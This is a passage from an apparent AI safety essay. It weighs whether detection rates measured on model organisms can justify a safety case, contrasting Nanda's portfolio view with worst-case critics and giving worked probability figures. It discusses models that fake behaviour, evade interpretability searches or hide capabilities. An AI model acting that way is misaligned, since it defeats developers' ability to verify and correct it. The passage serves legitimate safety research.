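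Other papers make similarly general claims. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the barriers remain even when a small error is allowed, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from an undecidability theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. Such general results concern procedures that must work for all systems, so a developer can't use them to judge whether the evidence about her own model is good enough.

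### Is calibrated evidence enough?

The hardest disagreement is about whether a safety case may rely on estimated detection rates. Nanda thinks it has to, because no method on the current path will be highly reliable (roughly, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) for AI systems much smarter than people. Nanda argues that interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioural evidence, though people often turn to it for certainty when they see that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour. Nanda would instead use interpretability as one layer among several, valued for a "de-correlated signal" that may catch what other methods miss.

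In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended a portfolio of methods and praised probes as a simple technique that works. In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete understanding of models. The team now prefers work that it can test on measurable safety-related tasks. This work should also produce the detection rates that a statistical argument needs.

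The opposing view is that averages are the wrong standard when failure could be catastrophic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that alignment research must bound the worst outcomes, including those an adversary or the system itself might cause. By this standard, if a model passes 99.9% of a benchmark, the few failures matter more than the score. Barrett and colleagues also observe that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation requires a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

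Model organisms can't provide that much evidence. For a search that finds nothing to lower the probability of a flaw from 5% to one in 10,000, it needs a sensitivity of 99.8% if its specificity is 95%. To show that sensitivity with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 1,660 detections in a row, all on flaws that resemble the real one. To reach one in ten million, they would need about 1.7 million detections in a row.

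Rejecting calibrated evidence would leave very little, as its supporters rightly argue, since nobody can prove by any other method that a large language model has no dangerous goal. But critics are right that a search's detection rate isn't fixed. It can fall when training has selected for models that the search misses, or when the model is trying to avoid detection. An average rate measured on harmless quirks doesn't rule out such a fall.

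Developers can partly meet the criticism by using the detection rate for the hardest group of organisms instead of the average. Suppose a search finds 98% of flaws planted by one method, 95% of those planted by another and 30% of those planted by a third. If the search finds no flaw in the real model, using the average of 74% would lower the probability of a flaw from 5% to 1.4%, while using the 30% rate would lower it only to 3.7%. The 3.7% figure is a better basis for a high-stakes decision if nobody knows how a real flaw would arise, but it still assumes that a real flaw is no harder to find than those in the hardest group.

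Whether such a figure is acceptable depends on what other safeguards would keep a flaw from causing a catastrophe. If people can detect and reverse the harm, a search that divides the odds of a flaw by even a modest factor may help justify a limited release. If they can't, the safety case has to show that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep a model safe even if it is working against its developers, usually argue this way, as one of them explains in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. But when the evidence of inability comes from behavioural tests, the argument holds only if the model isn't hiding what it can do, so it still depends on a premise about the model's goals.
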